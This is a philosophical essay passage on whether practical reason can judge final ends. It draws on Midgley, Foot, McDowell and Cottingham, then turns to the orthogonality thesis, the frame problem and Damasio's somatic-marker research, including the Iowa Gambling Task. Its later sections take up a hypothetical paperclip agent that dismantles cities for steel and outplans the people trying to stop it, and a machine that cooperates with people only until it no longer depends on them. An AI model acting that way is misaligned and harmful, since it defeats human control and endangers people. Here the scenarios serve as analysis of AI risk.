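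The point about memory comes from Charles Darwin. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he discusses swallows that fly south with the flock and leave a late brood to die in the nest. *Ethics and Evolution*, a Philosophy Now review of Midgley's *The Ethical Primate* (1994), describes this observation as the starting point of her account of how morality evolved. Darwin supposes that while the mother is feeding her young, her attachment to them is probably stronger than her urge to migrate. But the urge is with her all day, and she leaves once the nestlings are out of sight. The urge has passed by the end of the journey. Darwin thinks that if her mind were as active as a person's, she would then keep picturing her young dying of cold and hunger and feel an "agony of remorse".

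A real swallow presumably forgets. One that remembered would find that the motive she had acted on was gone while the one she had overridden was still there, and she might well dread the next autumn. Midgley thinks humans are in this position. Other social animals have conflicts too, she says, but they seem to settle them quickly and without much reflection. People go over their choices afterwards, so they need a system of priorities, and she thinks this is why every human culture has some kind of morality.

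"Cannot" is probably too strong, since many people put off a choice between two loyalties for decades, and some die without making it. It is more plausible that the delay harms them, because they feel regret and keep dropping plans.

The swallow's remorse does not show that she chose wrongly, either. If she had stayed, she would probably have died beside the nest and saved nobody. Her remorse shows only that one feeling outlasted another, and bad feelings can last too. Peter's grudge against George went on for years, and Darwin remarked in his second edition that hatred may be the most persistent feeling of all. Favoring lasting motives over passing ones is therefore not enough, and Midgley also needs the idea that a whole way of life can suit a creature's needs well or badly. On that view, a lifelong grudge can be a poor fit because of everything it shuts out.

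In "Wickedness: An Open Debate" (*The Philosophers' Magazine*, 2001), Midgley writes that we shape our moralities so that we can to some degree "harmonize our muddled and conflict-ridden emotional constitution" and find a way of life that suits it as far as possible. She adds that the attempt usually fails. So fit is a matter of degree, and someone can have reasonable priorities even if their emotions still conflict.

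Midgley counts this work as reasoning because she thinks rationality has two parts. Robson (2023) explains in *Mary Midgley’s Beast and man* that one part is cleverness, the calculating power that intelligence tests measure. The other is integration, which Midgley describes as "having a character, acting as a whole, having a firm and effective priority system". Integration goes beyond what Bostrom means by intelligence, which is close to cleverness.

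Putting priorities in order involves finding things out, so her argument may not depend only on widening the meaning of a word. Suppose a paramedic loves her work but misses her children's bedtime four nights a week. She takes an office job for three months and is home every evening, but finds that she is bored and short-tempered. She has learned something about herself that bears on what her life should contain. Hume could say that she has merely learned which life would satisfy her desires. Whether that description leaves anything out depends on whether a creature can need something it does not want.

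### Judging a living thing by its kind of life

Philippa Foot, one of the friends with whom Midgley began to study ethics at Oxford in the 1940s, also came to think that reason judges ends, but without using an argument from conflict. In 1972 she had held nearly the opposite. Her paper "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" compared morality with etiquette. Etiquette requires people to answer a third-person invitation in the third person, even if they don't care about etiquette, yet nobody is irrational just for ignoring the rule. Foot argued that the same is true of moral rules, so a man who cares nothing for justice may be a villain, but he is irrational only if he defeats his own purposes.

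She took this back in *Natural Goodness* (2001). The book begins with plants and animals, which we assess by the kind of life their species leads. An oak needs strong roots to stay upright, so an oak with feeble roots is defective. Wolves hunt together, so a wolf that eats its share but never joins the hunt is defective too. A blue tit without the blue patch on its head need not be defective if, as Foot supposes, the patch plays no part in how blue tits live.

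Her argument about people follows the same pattern:

1. A living thing is defective if it lacks something that its species depends on to live well.
2. Human beings cannot live well unless they can rely on each other's word, because they need so much from one another that they could not get by force.
3. So a person who breaks promises whenever it is convenient has a defect.
4. The defect lies in how that person recognises reasons and acts on them.
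5. So it is a defect of practical rationality.

Foot tells a story about the explorer Nicholas Miklouho-Maclay, who promised never to photograph a servant as a condition of hiring him. One day he found the man asleep and could have photographed him without anyone knowing, but he kept his word. On Foot's account, Miklouho-Maclay had a good reason to keep it, however much he wanted the photograph.

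Living well, for a human being, is more than surviving and having children. Foot admires a farm boy whom the Nazis executed for refusing to join the SS. She also denies that people who choose not to have children are defective, though an animal that failed to breed would be. These judgements are sensible, but they make it much harder to say what living well is for a person than for a wolf.

Foot's step from calling something a defect to calling it a failure of reason owes much to Quinn, who also devised the example of the man who turns on radios. Quinn asked what would be so important about practical rationality if people could be perfectly rational while pursuing disgraceful ends. Foot concluded that she had been wrong to start with a theory of rationality based on desires or interests and then ask whether morality could meet its standard. She now thought that no account of practical rationality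 could be right if it left out the goodness of ends.

An instrumentalist can answer Quinn by agreeing that rationality is less important than people think. Hubin more or less does this when he says that calling an action rationally advisable, in his sense, does not endorse it. So Quinn's question does not refute instrumentalism, but we have to choose between a thin notion of rationality, which is easy to apply but has little authority, and a richer one that would have authority if somebody could establish it.

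Foot and Midgley also differ in their evidence. Robson points out that Foot relied on common-sense judgements about living things, while Midgley drew on ethology, the study of animals in their natural surroundings. Midgley's claims are therefore easier to refute, since zoologists could find that she was wrong about what a social animal needs, but we can also learn something from them that we did not already assume.

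Elizabeth Anscombe, another of the Oxford friends, asked whether a person can want just anything. In *Intention* (1957) she imagines someone announcing, "I want a saucer of mud." Listeners would probably ask what for. If the speaker answers that it isn't for anything, and that it isn't beautiful or interesting or a souvenir, they won't understand him. Anscombe thought that a person who wants something must see it as good in some way. Midgley, in *A Golden Manifesto, Part II*, recalls a similar example of Foot's, in which someone takes pride in clasping one hand on top of the other three times in an hour. We could understand the pride if he were ill and could barely move, or if the gesture defied a tyrant, but not without some such background.

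The requirement that an end be intelligible still allows atrocious ends, since Anscombe accepted that a Nazi could explain what he saw in a murderous aim. It also doesn't rule out a machine that collects saucers of mud. We might doubt that the machine wants mud in the way people want things, but it could still dig, and we could predict where it would dig even if we didn't see the point.

Alasdair MacIntyre's *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) adds an account of how people come to reason about their ends. Everyone begins life helpless, and most people are helpless again when they are ill or old. A small child goes after what she wants. She learns to stand back and ask whether it is good for her because parents and teachers who care what becomes of her ask her first. Adults still need friends to tell them when they are deceiving themselves. MacIntyre concludes that people cannot become independent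 reasoners, or remain good ones, without relationships of generosity and trust in which no one keeps a strict account of who owes what.

A critic could accept this as a description of how people learn and still deny that it limits what they may aim at afterwards. A con man, for example, also learned from people who loved him. MacIntyre's argument works better against people who think their reasoning owes nothing to anyone than against someone who knows what he owes others and does not care.

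### From human needs to human good

In *Neo-Naturalism and its Pitfalls*, a 1983 paper about Midgley's *Beast and Man*, Cottingham denies that she can get from facts about people to conclusions about how they should live. He notes that she starts from what people want, and bullies want to torment the weak. Midgley says that anything we want must have something good about it, in a minimal sense, or we could not want it. Cottingham replies that the bully's pleasure is no argument at all for bullying and makes it worse.

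Needs look more promising than wants. Cottingham says that if he merely wants some caviar, a kind friend may tell him to go on wanting, but if he has swallowed a rare poison and caviar is the only antidote, the friend ought to find him some. But we always need things *for* something. A list of what people need to survive would tell us little about how to live. A list of what they need for a fulfilled life would tell us more, but we can't write it without already having some idea of what a fulfilled life is.

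Cottingham makes the same point about the word "natural", to which Midgley gives two senses. In the weak sense, whatever people do is natural, including the sexual abuse of children. In the strong sense, to call something natural is to recommend it. He argues that conclusions about the good life do not follow from what is natural in the weak sense, and that calling something natural in the strong sense already assumes the conclusion. He cites the Marquis de Sade, who defended his tastes by saying that nature had made people's inclinations as varied as their faces.

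Midgley answers that the strong sense has factual content. When she calls playing with one's children natural, she means that it fills a need that a substitute could not easily fill. Evidence could support or undermine that claim. She would be wrong if parents who never played with their children turned out to be just as content, and their children did too. De Sade's inclinations may have been as real as anyone's, but to call them natural in this sense, he would have to show that he needed to act on them and that nothing else would have done instead.

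Cottingham grants that raising children deeply satisfies many people, but he says that such facts describe tendencies with many exceptions, such as hermits and people who avoid parenthood. Cows placed in a lush meadow will eat grass and thrive, but people differ so much that no comparable list of facts about them obliges a rational person to accept one view of how to live. Even if everyone shared a tendency, he adds, a person could decide to redirect it, as a nun does when she gives up having children for something she values more.

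Midgley can allow for the nun. She sees specialised lives like this as bargains that give up some goods to get others, and whether a bargain is worthwhile depends on how human nature responds to it. She compares such lives to a beech hedge, which stands up to gales better than a free-growing beech but never attains the free-growing tree's full shape. Cottingham answers with the example of a scientist who gives up family, friends and fortune to work for years in a dingy laboratory. People will call him heroic or fanatical depending on whether they think the work was worth it. They might still agree about every fact of his life, including how lonely he was.

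He is right about the scientist. We can't work out what a discovery is worth from information about loneliness. But Midgley doesn't need to rank every life. If the scientist had given up his friendships to count the bricks in his street, almost everyone would readily say he had chosen badly, and facts about what people need would largely explain why. Her approach is much more useful for showing that some priorities suit people badly than for choosing among the many that suit them tolerably well. Differences among people don't count against her approach either. Penicillin cures some people and makes others seriously ill, but facts about the body are still relevant to what each patient should take.

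In a 2016 essay, Midgley defends the move from facts to values with an example from Anscombe. I order potatoes, and you deliver them and send me a bill. These facts make it true that I owe you money, and I have a duty to pay what I owe. Cottingham had already considered a similar word, "discourteous", which both describes behaviour and criticises it. He said that we could always coin a neutral word for the same behaviour. McDowell and others have doubted this, because someone with no sense of what is offensive about discourtesy might be unable to tell which new remarks the neutral word applied to. Cottingham could accept this and still maintain that someone who understood "discourteous" perfectly might not care about being discourteous. The dispute would then be about whether values must matter to everyone who understands them, rather than whether facts can support values.

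### The wolf that asks why

If general truths about a species have exceptions, an individual can wonder whether it is an exception. John McDowell builds an objection on this in "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995), written for a collection in Foot's honour. He imagines a wolf that acquires reason. It used to hunt with the pack without question, but now it can step back from the impulse to join in and ask why it should. If we tell it that wolves need to hunt together, it can agree but reply that it would do even better by dozing while the others hunt and then sharing the meal.

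The wolf has made no logical mistake. Human beings have thirty-two teeth, but it does not follow that you have thirty-two. Similarly, wolves in general need to cooperate, but this wolf may not need to pull its weight. McDowell thinks that nature limits which ways of life are possible, but that once an animal can reason, the habits of its species no longer settle what it should do. He thinks people come to see the point of acting justly through their upbringing, and that no argument from biology could show it to someone whose upbringing had left them blind to it.

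Foot considers a sceptic who asks why he should do what a good human being would do. She replies that if acting well is part of acting rationally, he is asking for a reason to act rationally, and no such reason could exist. This reply is fair if she has already shown that reason requires cooperation. The wolf in the grass disputes that, so her reply will not persuade it.

Midgley has a better answer, because her wolf can question some of its motives while keeping others. In her 1973 essay, she describes wolves as affectionate mates and parents, loyal to the pack, with elaborate ceremonies of greeting and reassurance. A wolf that began to reason would presumably still have these attachments. If it kept dozing through the hunt, it would have to watch companions it was fond of take the risks and then greet them as if nothing had happened. Such a wolf has its own reasons to join in, which don't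 depend on any general truth about wolves.

How far this holds depends on the wolf's motives. A wolf that had weak attachments, or that could doze without qualms, would lack the same motives as Hume's sensible knave. Foot would call that wolf defective, and the pack would have good reason to drive it out, but it is hard to see what mistake in reasoning Foot or the pack could point out to it.

### Whether harmony is one more desire

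A Humean can accept nearly everything in Midgley's argument from conflict and reject only its conclusion. People have many desires, suffer when these clash, and would like to suffer less. They therefore want some harmony among their desires, and reason helps them achieve it. Harmony is then one more end that reason serves, and nobody has shown that reason chooses ends.

Midgley could object that, unlike ordinary desires, the desire for harmony is not optional. Someone who did not care about harmony and changed course with every impulse could hardly finish anything that took sustained effort. The Humean can agree and say that this makes harmony a means to almost everything else people want. Either way, the need for harmony is a reason to have *some* stable order of priorities, but not any particular one.

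Midgley adds, as she does about Peter, that a consistent set of aims can still fit human needs badly. A hypothetical case can test whether this goes beyond Hume. After a bitter divorce, a man trains himself out of wanting company, and at sixty he has no friends and wants none. His desires are fully consistent. Midgley would probably say that he has arranged his life badly, because he still needs company even though he no longer wants it.

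There might be good evidence for this. Perhaps he comes alive for a week when his niece visits, and then tells himself that she was a nuisance. But then a Humean of Williams's kind can also say that he has reason to see more of her, because vivid and honest reflection on the visit would make him want to. The two views lead to the same advice for most people, because people, unlike machines or swallows, rarely lose a deep need so completely that nothing could make them feel it again.

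The two views disagree only if no experience or reflection could bring the man to want company. Midgley can still call his life a poor one for a human being. The Humean can agree, in the way one might say that a plant is doing badly, but deny that the man is being unreasonable. The dispute is then about whether a creature has a reason to avoid what is bad for it, even if nothing could make it care. Foot thinks it does, because she holds that reasons depend on what human beings need to live well. Midgley's argument does not settle this, because it relies on conflicts that a creature feels.

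### Creatures with another constitution

On Darwin's account, morality depends on what kind of animal has become intelligent. In *The Descent of Man* he says that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a moral sense if its intellect developed as far as ours, but he adds that it need not be the same as ours. If people grew up in exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he writes, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

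These bee-like people would have consciences. They would notice, as we do, that some instincts are stronger or more lasting than others, and they would feel remorse if a passing impulse overcame a lasting one. A worker who let her brother live because she briefly felt sorry for him might lie awake over it, as one of us might after a betrayal.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick disagreed, writing that a superior bee "would aspire to a milder solution of the population question". Darwin replied in a footnote that many human societies had limited their populations by killing baby girls, so he doubted that intelligence would lead bees to a milder method.

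On Midgley's view, Darwin's position seems stronger, though Sidgwick is partly right. A reflective bee might have some fondness for her brothers and might ask whether the hive still needed to kill them when honey was plentiful. Reflection could then make her gentler, but only because she was already fond of them. If bees had no such feeling and the killing met their needs, a way of life that included it would fit them well and would be reasonable for them in Midgley's sense.

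The bees' aims would not have to be good for us either. Midgley remarks in her 1973 essay that early hunters felt morally superior to the wolves that hunted them, though a wolf hunting a man was doing what the man did when he hunted deer. The wolf's way of life suits wolves even when it harms people. Similarly, an intelligent species that needed our farmland for its young could take the land with its priorities in order and no inner conflict, and we would be just as reasonable to fight back.

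Engineers might also create beings with a different constitution. Cottingham imagines genetic engineers who redesign human beings and need not treat our present wants as given. He quotes a passage by Arthur C. Clarke in which explorers move their minds into metal and plastic and finally into light, and he says their flourishing would not be human flourishing. He raises this as an objection to Midgley, since it suggests that people can aim at goods outside their present nature. He also replies on her behalf that no individual can redesign himself, so each of us still has to start from the desires we have. This reply is sound for people, but a machine that could rewrite its own motives might not have to take them as given.

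Foot's approach leads to a similar conclusion. She holds that we learn what is good in a wolf or a bee by looking at how wolves or bees live. She distinguishes this from the goodness of a sharp knife, which depends on our interests. A machine that destroyed its makers would be a bad product, as a knife with a loose blade is. But it would not follow that the machine was failing by a standard of its own, and it is doubtful whether a manufactured thing has a kind of life that could supply one.

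### An agent with a single motive

The paperclip agent poses a different problem for Midgley's argument, which starts from conflicting motives, because this agent has only one goal. Memories of the nest would not trouble a swallow that had only ever wanted to fly south, however intelligent she became.

Having several goals would not necessarily make the argument apply to the agent. Suppose a machine values a paperclip at 2 and a staple at 1, and has enough steel for 100 paperclips or 150 staples. The paperclips score 200 and the staples score 150, so it makes paperclips. It has no conflict to resolve, because its utility function already fixes their relative value. Midgley says that the human constitution does not supply a ready-made system of priorities, but this machine's does. It therefore has no need to deliberate about what matters to it, and no reason to regret not making staples.

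*Mary Midgley quotations* includes a passage from *Beast and Man* which says that an obsessive creature, always under the control of a single kind of motive, would not survive. That is probably true of animals. A hawk would soon catch a finch that cared only about seeds. Animals need fear, hunger and affection as separate motives because most of them cannot work out in advance everything that their survival requires. But an agent with enough foresight could care only about seeds and still avoid the hawk, because being caught would stop it from getting more seeds. It would treat food, safety and allies as instrumental goals, and its behavior might look as varied as any animal's. It might also need quick reflexes, since planning takes time, but having a reflex to duck would not mean that it valued anything else for its own sake.

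A system that acquires its goals in training, rather than from a written utility function, might end up with several conflicting tendencies and no fixed rule for trading them off. If it also remembered and thought about what it had done, much of Midgley's argument would apply to it, and it would have reason to work out priorities. But those priorities would have to suit its own tendencies. Becoming better integrated could make it kinder if kindness were among its deeper tendencies, but might remove its kindness if that were a shallow habit that got in the way of everything else.

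### Whether practical reason requires needs

Defenders of the fit view can reply that the paperclip agent is not a counterexample, because something without needs or a social life lacks the capacity for practical reason. It only calculates, and we describe it as having aims because that is convenient. Robson reads Midgley in roughly this way. She says an artificial intelligence might work through arguments and difficult formulas, but Midgley would not call it rational, because it does so without any wider consideration of context, reasons and character. Robson is extending the distinction between cleverness and integration, and her extension fits a pocket calculator better than a machine that can plan for decades and anticipate how people will respond.

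Three arguments might support the reply. Midgley adopted Kant's claim that a rational being must be social. MacIntyre's account of childhood suggests that people learn to question their own desires only from others. On Foot's view, reasons for action come from what a living thing needs to live well, so a thing that is not alive has none.

MacIntyre's observations are the most solid of the three, but they concern how human beings acquire the ability to question their own ends, and something else might acquire it differently. A calculator, for example, can do arithmetic without having been taught it the way people are. Questioning one's own ends is much less like arithmetic than that comparison suggests, and it may well take a history of living with others. But this would only mean that the paperclip agent never questions its ends, which everybody already assumed.

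The Kantian claim may be true of any fully rational being. But if it means only that such a being must be able to understand other agents and deal with them, the paperclip agent can meet it by bargaining and making threats. To exclude that agent, the claim would have to mean that a rational being must care about others for their own sake, and it would then need an argument that did not rely on how human beings happen to live.

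The oddest result comes from Foot's view, on which a machine with no needs has no reasons and so cannot act against reason, even when it takes a city apart for the steel. It is no more unreasonable than a landslide that buries a village. Anyone who calls the paperclip agent's aim unreasonable must therefore hold that the agent has a nature that the aim doesn't fit, and whether a machine has such a nature depends on the particular machine.

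A machine that depended on people for electricity, repairs and new parts would have a reason to cooperate with them, but only until it could get these things in some other way. Human dependence is different, because people value the company of those who look after them as well as the care itself. A man who could buy every service he required would still have reason to want friends. Somebody would have to give a machine a similar need for company, or it would have to develop one, before MacIntyre's argument could show that it had a lasting reason to care what became of us.

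## Whether intelligent choice depends on emotion

Some philosophers and scientists think that an agent without emotion, or something like it, could not tell which facts matter to a decision, and so could not choose well. If they are right, any machine capable of running the world's steel industry would need something like feelings. Nothing so far shows that a clever machine would need company, but this view might change that.

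Unlike the arguments about irrational ends, this one concerns what an agent is able to do. Parfit could call the paperclip agent irrational and still expect it to outwit everybody. On the view considered here, an agent with no feelings would be too muddled to outwit anyone. The argument runs like this:

1. To choose well, an agent has to ignore almost everything it could think about.
2. It cannot decide what to ignore by thinking about each thing in turn, because that is the work it needs to avoid.
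3. Only emotion, or something much like it, can pick out what matters beforehand.
4. So an agent with nothing like emotion could not choose well.

The orthogonality thesis could be true even if intelligent choice depends on emotion. An agent that delighted in paperclips and dreaded rust would have emotions and would still turn cities into paperclips. To rule out such an agent, a critic must also argue that the emotions needed for intelligent choice bring certain final goals with them, such as getting on with others.

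### Too many facts to check

AI researchers were the first to meet the difficulty, in the 1960s, when they were writing a machine's knowledge as sentences of logic. They named it the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simple example. One sentence says that painting a thing gives it a new colour, and another says that moving it gives it a new position. If a machine paints a red box blue and then moves it to the garden, it cannot conclude that the box is still blue, because neither sentence rules out boxes changing colour when they move.

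Programmers could add a sentence that rules this out, but they would need one for nearly every pairing of an action with a property. A machine with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need almost 100,000 of them, nearly all stating that an action leaves a property unchanged. Logicians have more or less solved this version of the problem by giving the machine a default rule that things stay as they are unless it has evidence to the contrary.

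Philosophers took up the wider question of how a mind that knows a great deal finds the few things relevant to what it is doing. A robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard should update its belief about where the cup is, but not its belief about the temperature of the room. If there was a spoon in the cup, it should also update its belief about where the spoon is. A robot that knew as much as a person could not go through all its beliefs every time it moved an arm.

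Telling the robot to check only the relevant beliefs does not help, because relevance depends on the job. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the pot. If it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is bare. Jerry Fodor compared this to Hamlet's problem of not knowing when to stop thinking.

People usually manage this without noticing, though they sometimes fail badly. Seager, in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, retells the story of a man whose job was to clean petrol tankers. He began filling a tank with water to drive out the vapour, came back an hour later, and found it too dark to see how high the water was, so he lit a cigarette lighter. He surely knew that petrol vapour burns, but he didn't think of it when he needed to.

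### De Sousa's proposal

In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), the philosopher Ronald de Sousa proposed that emotions usually keep people out of this trouble by making some things stand out before reasoning begins. A woman who hears footsteps behind her in a dark alley stops thinking about supper and starts looking for lit windows, without first having to work out that supper is irrelevant.

De Sousa compared emotions to perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two lines of equal length make them look unequal, even after you have measured them, because what you know doesn't affect what you see. He thought that emotions, too, are temporarily unaffected by what a person knows, and so limit the facts and options the person considers.

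People learn many of their emotional responses from what Ronald de Sousa called paradigm scenarios, typical situations that pair a kind of event with a normal response. They meet these scenarios first in early childhood and later in stories. As Seager points out, nobody is born afraid of red lights, but a red light on the instrument panel can terrify a pilot at once.

The comparison with perception may pick out the wrong feature of emotions. Majeed argues in *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?* that emotions guide attention because they feel good or bad, and so present their objects as good or bad. Being cut off from belief does not by itself guide attention, but it makes emotions faster and harder to overrule, which is useful in danger. It also helps explain why someone can go on fearing a neighbour's dog that they judge to be harmless.

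Ransom's *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem* raises a more serious difficulty, which is that what people should feel about a thing depends on the situation. A knife is helpful when someone is making supper and threatening in other circumstances. People therefore have to recognise the situation before the appropriate emotion can guide them, and whatever process recognises it has already solved the harder part of the problem.

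This is a little hasty, because feeling and recognition could correct each other. A man teasing his brother may feel uneasy before he knows why, look again, and see that his brother has stopped laughing. His unease helped him understand the situation. But this defence makes emotion one contributor among several.

Even when people know what situation they are in, things other than emotion narrow their choices. Ransom observes that most of us never consider going to work by private helicopter because we don't have one, not because we wouldn't enjoy it. Ransom concludes that emotions are at most one kind of rule of thumb among others. That would be a good enough reason for people to have emotions, but it doesn't support the claim that only emotions could narrow our choices.

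### Heylighen's argument from self-maintenance

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that values of some kind are indispensable, whether or not anyone feels them. His argument starts with what it takes to stay alive:

1. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself from food and energy, or it dies.
2. Natural selection has therefore given living things internal tests that stand in for death. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it.
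3. These tests direct attention as well as choice, so they also filter what the creature considers.
4. An agent that kept its knowledge separate from its values would have no such filter.
5. Without a filter, it would face a search that no computer could finish.
6. So real intelligence cannot be separate from values.

The first step contrasts organisms with things like rivers. A thirsty animal will walk a long way to find water, but a river that dries up does nothing to refill itself. Heylighen takes the idea of internal tests from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who called them vicarious selectors. Even bacteria have them, since a bacterium changes direction when it senses that food is getting scarcer. More complex animals add tests that work further ahead, so a person who sees a thorn bush can avoid it without being scratched first.

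He supports the claim about search with arithmetic. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game has 60 turns, there are 30^60 possible games, or about 4 × 10^88, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Someone writing a 500-word answer with a vocabulary of 10,000 words could write 10,000^500, or 10^2000, different answers, which is too many for anything to examine them all.

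These numbers show that no agent can consider everything, but not that an agent with one final goal would have to try. Chess is a good example, because machines play it far better than people. *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go Through Self-Play* (Silver et al., 2018) describes AlphaZero, a program that was given the rules and learned the rest by playing against itself. Its only feedback was whether it had won, drawn or lost. It learned to judge which moves deserved attention, and it beat the strongest conventional program while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second.

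AlphaZero needed a filter, as Heylighen would predict, but it developed one that served its single goal, and it had no body to maintain. Heylighen could reply that a chessboard is a tiny closed world, and that there is no list of legal moves outside it. He would be right that this makes the task harder, but it doesn't explain why a filter for making paperclips would be any harder to learn than one for survival.

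His own account of evolution suggests that it need not be. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving offspring, and he says this one test produced taste, pain, fear and curiosity. A training process that favoured whatever led to more paperclips might likewise produce many specialised tests, including alarm at falling steel supplies and interest in new alloys.

The comparison with evolution also gives him a better argument. As Midgley observed, animals mostly want particular things, such as water or warmth, rather than survival itself. A system trained to make paperclips might similarly end up wanting shiny metal or busy factories for their own sake. This is a reason to doubt that training would produce a pure paperclip-maker, but it does not show that such an agent is impossible or suggest that the system would want what people need.

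Heylighen also argues that an agent that tried to remove every obstacle to its goal would never finish. It would have to plan for hurricanes, termites, burrowing rodents and nesting birds, and for the ways its plans affected one another. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but introduces rust. But factory owners don't plan like this. They insure against fire, keep spare parts, and deal with nesting birds when they arrive. A paperclip agent could do the same, and to be dangerous it would only have to plan better than the people trying to stop it.

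He thinks a system can be intelligent without feeling anything. He credits language models with remarkable intelligence and a good sense of relevance, which he thinks they absorb from human writing. But he denies that they have feelings, because they have no living body that events could help or harm. If he is right about them, a system can choose intelligently using values it picked up elsewhere, without emotion or any need to keep itself alive.

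### Reasoning well and deciding badly

The best-known evidence that people need emotion to decide comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. *Severe Disturbance of Higher Cognition After Bilateral Frontal Lobe Ablation* (Eslinger and Damasio, 1985) described an accountant, called EVR, who had a brain tumour removed when he was 35. Afterwards his intelligence tested as superior, but he lost his savings in a business with a disreputable partner, could not keep a job, and went through two divorces.

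Small decisions took him hours. To choose a restaurant, he discussed each one's seating plan, menu, atmosphere and management, then drove past each one to see how busy it was, and still could not decide. He seemed unable to tell when to stop thinking.

He did very well in the laboratory. For *Preserved Access and Processing of Social Knowledge in a Patient With Acquired Sociopathy* (1991), Saver and Damasio gave him stories about social and moral problems. He thought of as many solutions as healthy people did, foresaw their consequences, and found workable means to the characters' ends. Antonio Damasio, who calls him Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994), reports that he ended one such session by saying, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

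Damasio noticed that Elliot described his own ruin without apparent distress. He proposed that people normally rely on "somatic markers". When someone has a bad experience, the brain links the situation to the bodily changes that went with it, such as a tightening stomach. *Unconscious knowledge* explains that a similar situation later brings back the same kind of feeling, often without the bodily change itself. The feeling can rule out a bad option before the person has thought it through. Elliot could no longer form or use these links, so his options all looked much alike.

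A single patient can't establish this, because damage to that part of the brain could have several effects. Ransom adds that the laboratory results count against any claim that emotion is necessary for reasoning in general. If patients like Elliot have lost their somatic markers and still solve moral, social and practical problems on paper, then solving such problems does not require somatic markers. The markers seem to matter mostly for choices that affect the person choosing.

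Elliot's brain had lost a part that the rest of it relied on. A clever machine designed without feelings might not rely on them, so his case doesn't show that such a machine would be helpless.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's group devised a card game to test the idea on more people. A player starts with play money and repeatedly picks a card from one of four decks. Every card wins something, but some also carry a loss, and nobody tells the player which decks are good. *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* describes how the decks differ. With the standard wins of $100 and $50, ten cards from each come out like this:

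| Deck | Win on each card | Cards with a loss | Total losses | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 5 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | 1 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | 5 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | 1 | $250 | +$250 |

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy*, gave the game to ten healthy people and six patients with ventromedial damage. They measured how much each player's skin sweated before each choice. They also stopped the game after 20 cards, and every ten cards after that, to ask what the player thought was going on.

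By about the tenth card, the healthy players were sweating slightly more before reaching for a bad deck. They began to avoid the bad decks before they could say why, and reported a hunch only at around card 50. Seven of the ten eventually worked out how the game was arranged, and the other three still played well. The patients never showed this increase in sweating. Three of them worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

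The experimenters took this to mean that unconscious feelings guide good choices before knowledge does. But they had little evidence of what players knew. *Emotion-based learning* reports that they asked only two broad questions, what players knew about the game and how they felt about it. A player who suspected that deck A was a bad bet might well have left that out.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, tested forty healthy people in two groups. They asked one group the original questions and got much the same results as before. They gave the other group a detailed questionnaire which, according to *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, asked players to rate each deck, explain the rating, and estimate what the deck would win or lose on average. Their answers showed that most players knew which decks were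 better as soon as they began to favour them, and often sooner. They reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it.

Damasio's group answered that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and had not measured sweating. They added that somatic markers need not be unconscious, since a feeling might be what turns knowledge into action. With this reply they kept the hypothesis but gave up the most striking part of the 1997 result. The reply also fits the three patients who knew which decks were bad but still chose from them.

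Later experiments filled some of the gaps. In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge but not differential somatic activity*, Fernie and Tunney (2013) questioned players every ten cards and measured how much they sweated. Players improved after they had gained some knowledge, and the improvement did not depend on an earlier difference in sweating between good and bad decks. In *Performance Under Stress*, an experiment that also tracked players' eyes, unstressed players knew enough to choose well after the first block of cards. The paper sensibly cautions that repeatedly asking people to rate the decks may push them to think harder than they otherwise would.

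The pooled results of twenty studies suggest that sweating before a choice has a small to moderate correlation with how well people play. Feelings may be helping them choose, but the same correlation could arise if people sweat before a bad deck because they already know it is bad.

The patients may fail because they have trouble reversing a learned preference, rather than trouble feeling the risk. In the standard order of the cards, the bad decks look better at first because their heavy losses come later, so a player has to form a preference and then reverse it. Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-Making*, rearranged the cards so that losses turned up in the first few draws. Patients with ventromedial damage then played as well as healthy people.

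Evidence about the body also counts against a simple version of Damasio's idea. North and O'Carroll (2001), in *Decision Making in Patients With Spinal Cord Damage*, found that people whose injuries cut off most signals from body to brain played the game normally. Damasio can reply that the brain can imitate a bodily feeling without the body. That may be true, but his idea then relies only on a signal inside the brain that marks an option as bad, and one could build such a signal into a machine with no body.

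### What psychopaths lack

Elliot seemed to feel too little to run his own life. Psychopathy raises the separate question of whether someone can reason well while caring very little about other people. Psychologists usually measure psychopathy with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, which scores a person on twenty traits, including glib charm, lying, lack of guilt, lack of empathy and impulsiveness.

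*Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (Sánchez de Ribera et al., 2019) combined the results of many studies and found a very weak negative correlation (−0.07) between intelligence and total psychopathy scores. Variation in one accounts for about half a percent of the variation in the other. Charm and manipulativeness went with slightly higher intelligence, and shallow emotion with slightly lower. Many such studies use prisoners, so they miss any psychopaths whose intelligence keeps them out of prison.

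The evidence about moral judgement has shifted. Blair (1995), in *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality*, used a test that young children can pass. Children say that hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine with permission. Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. Unlike the other offenders, the psychopaths did not draw this distinction, and they were less likely to mention the harm to victims when explaining why an act was wrong.

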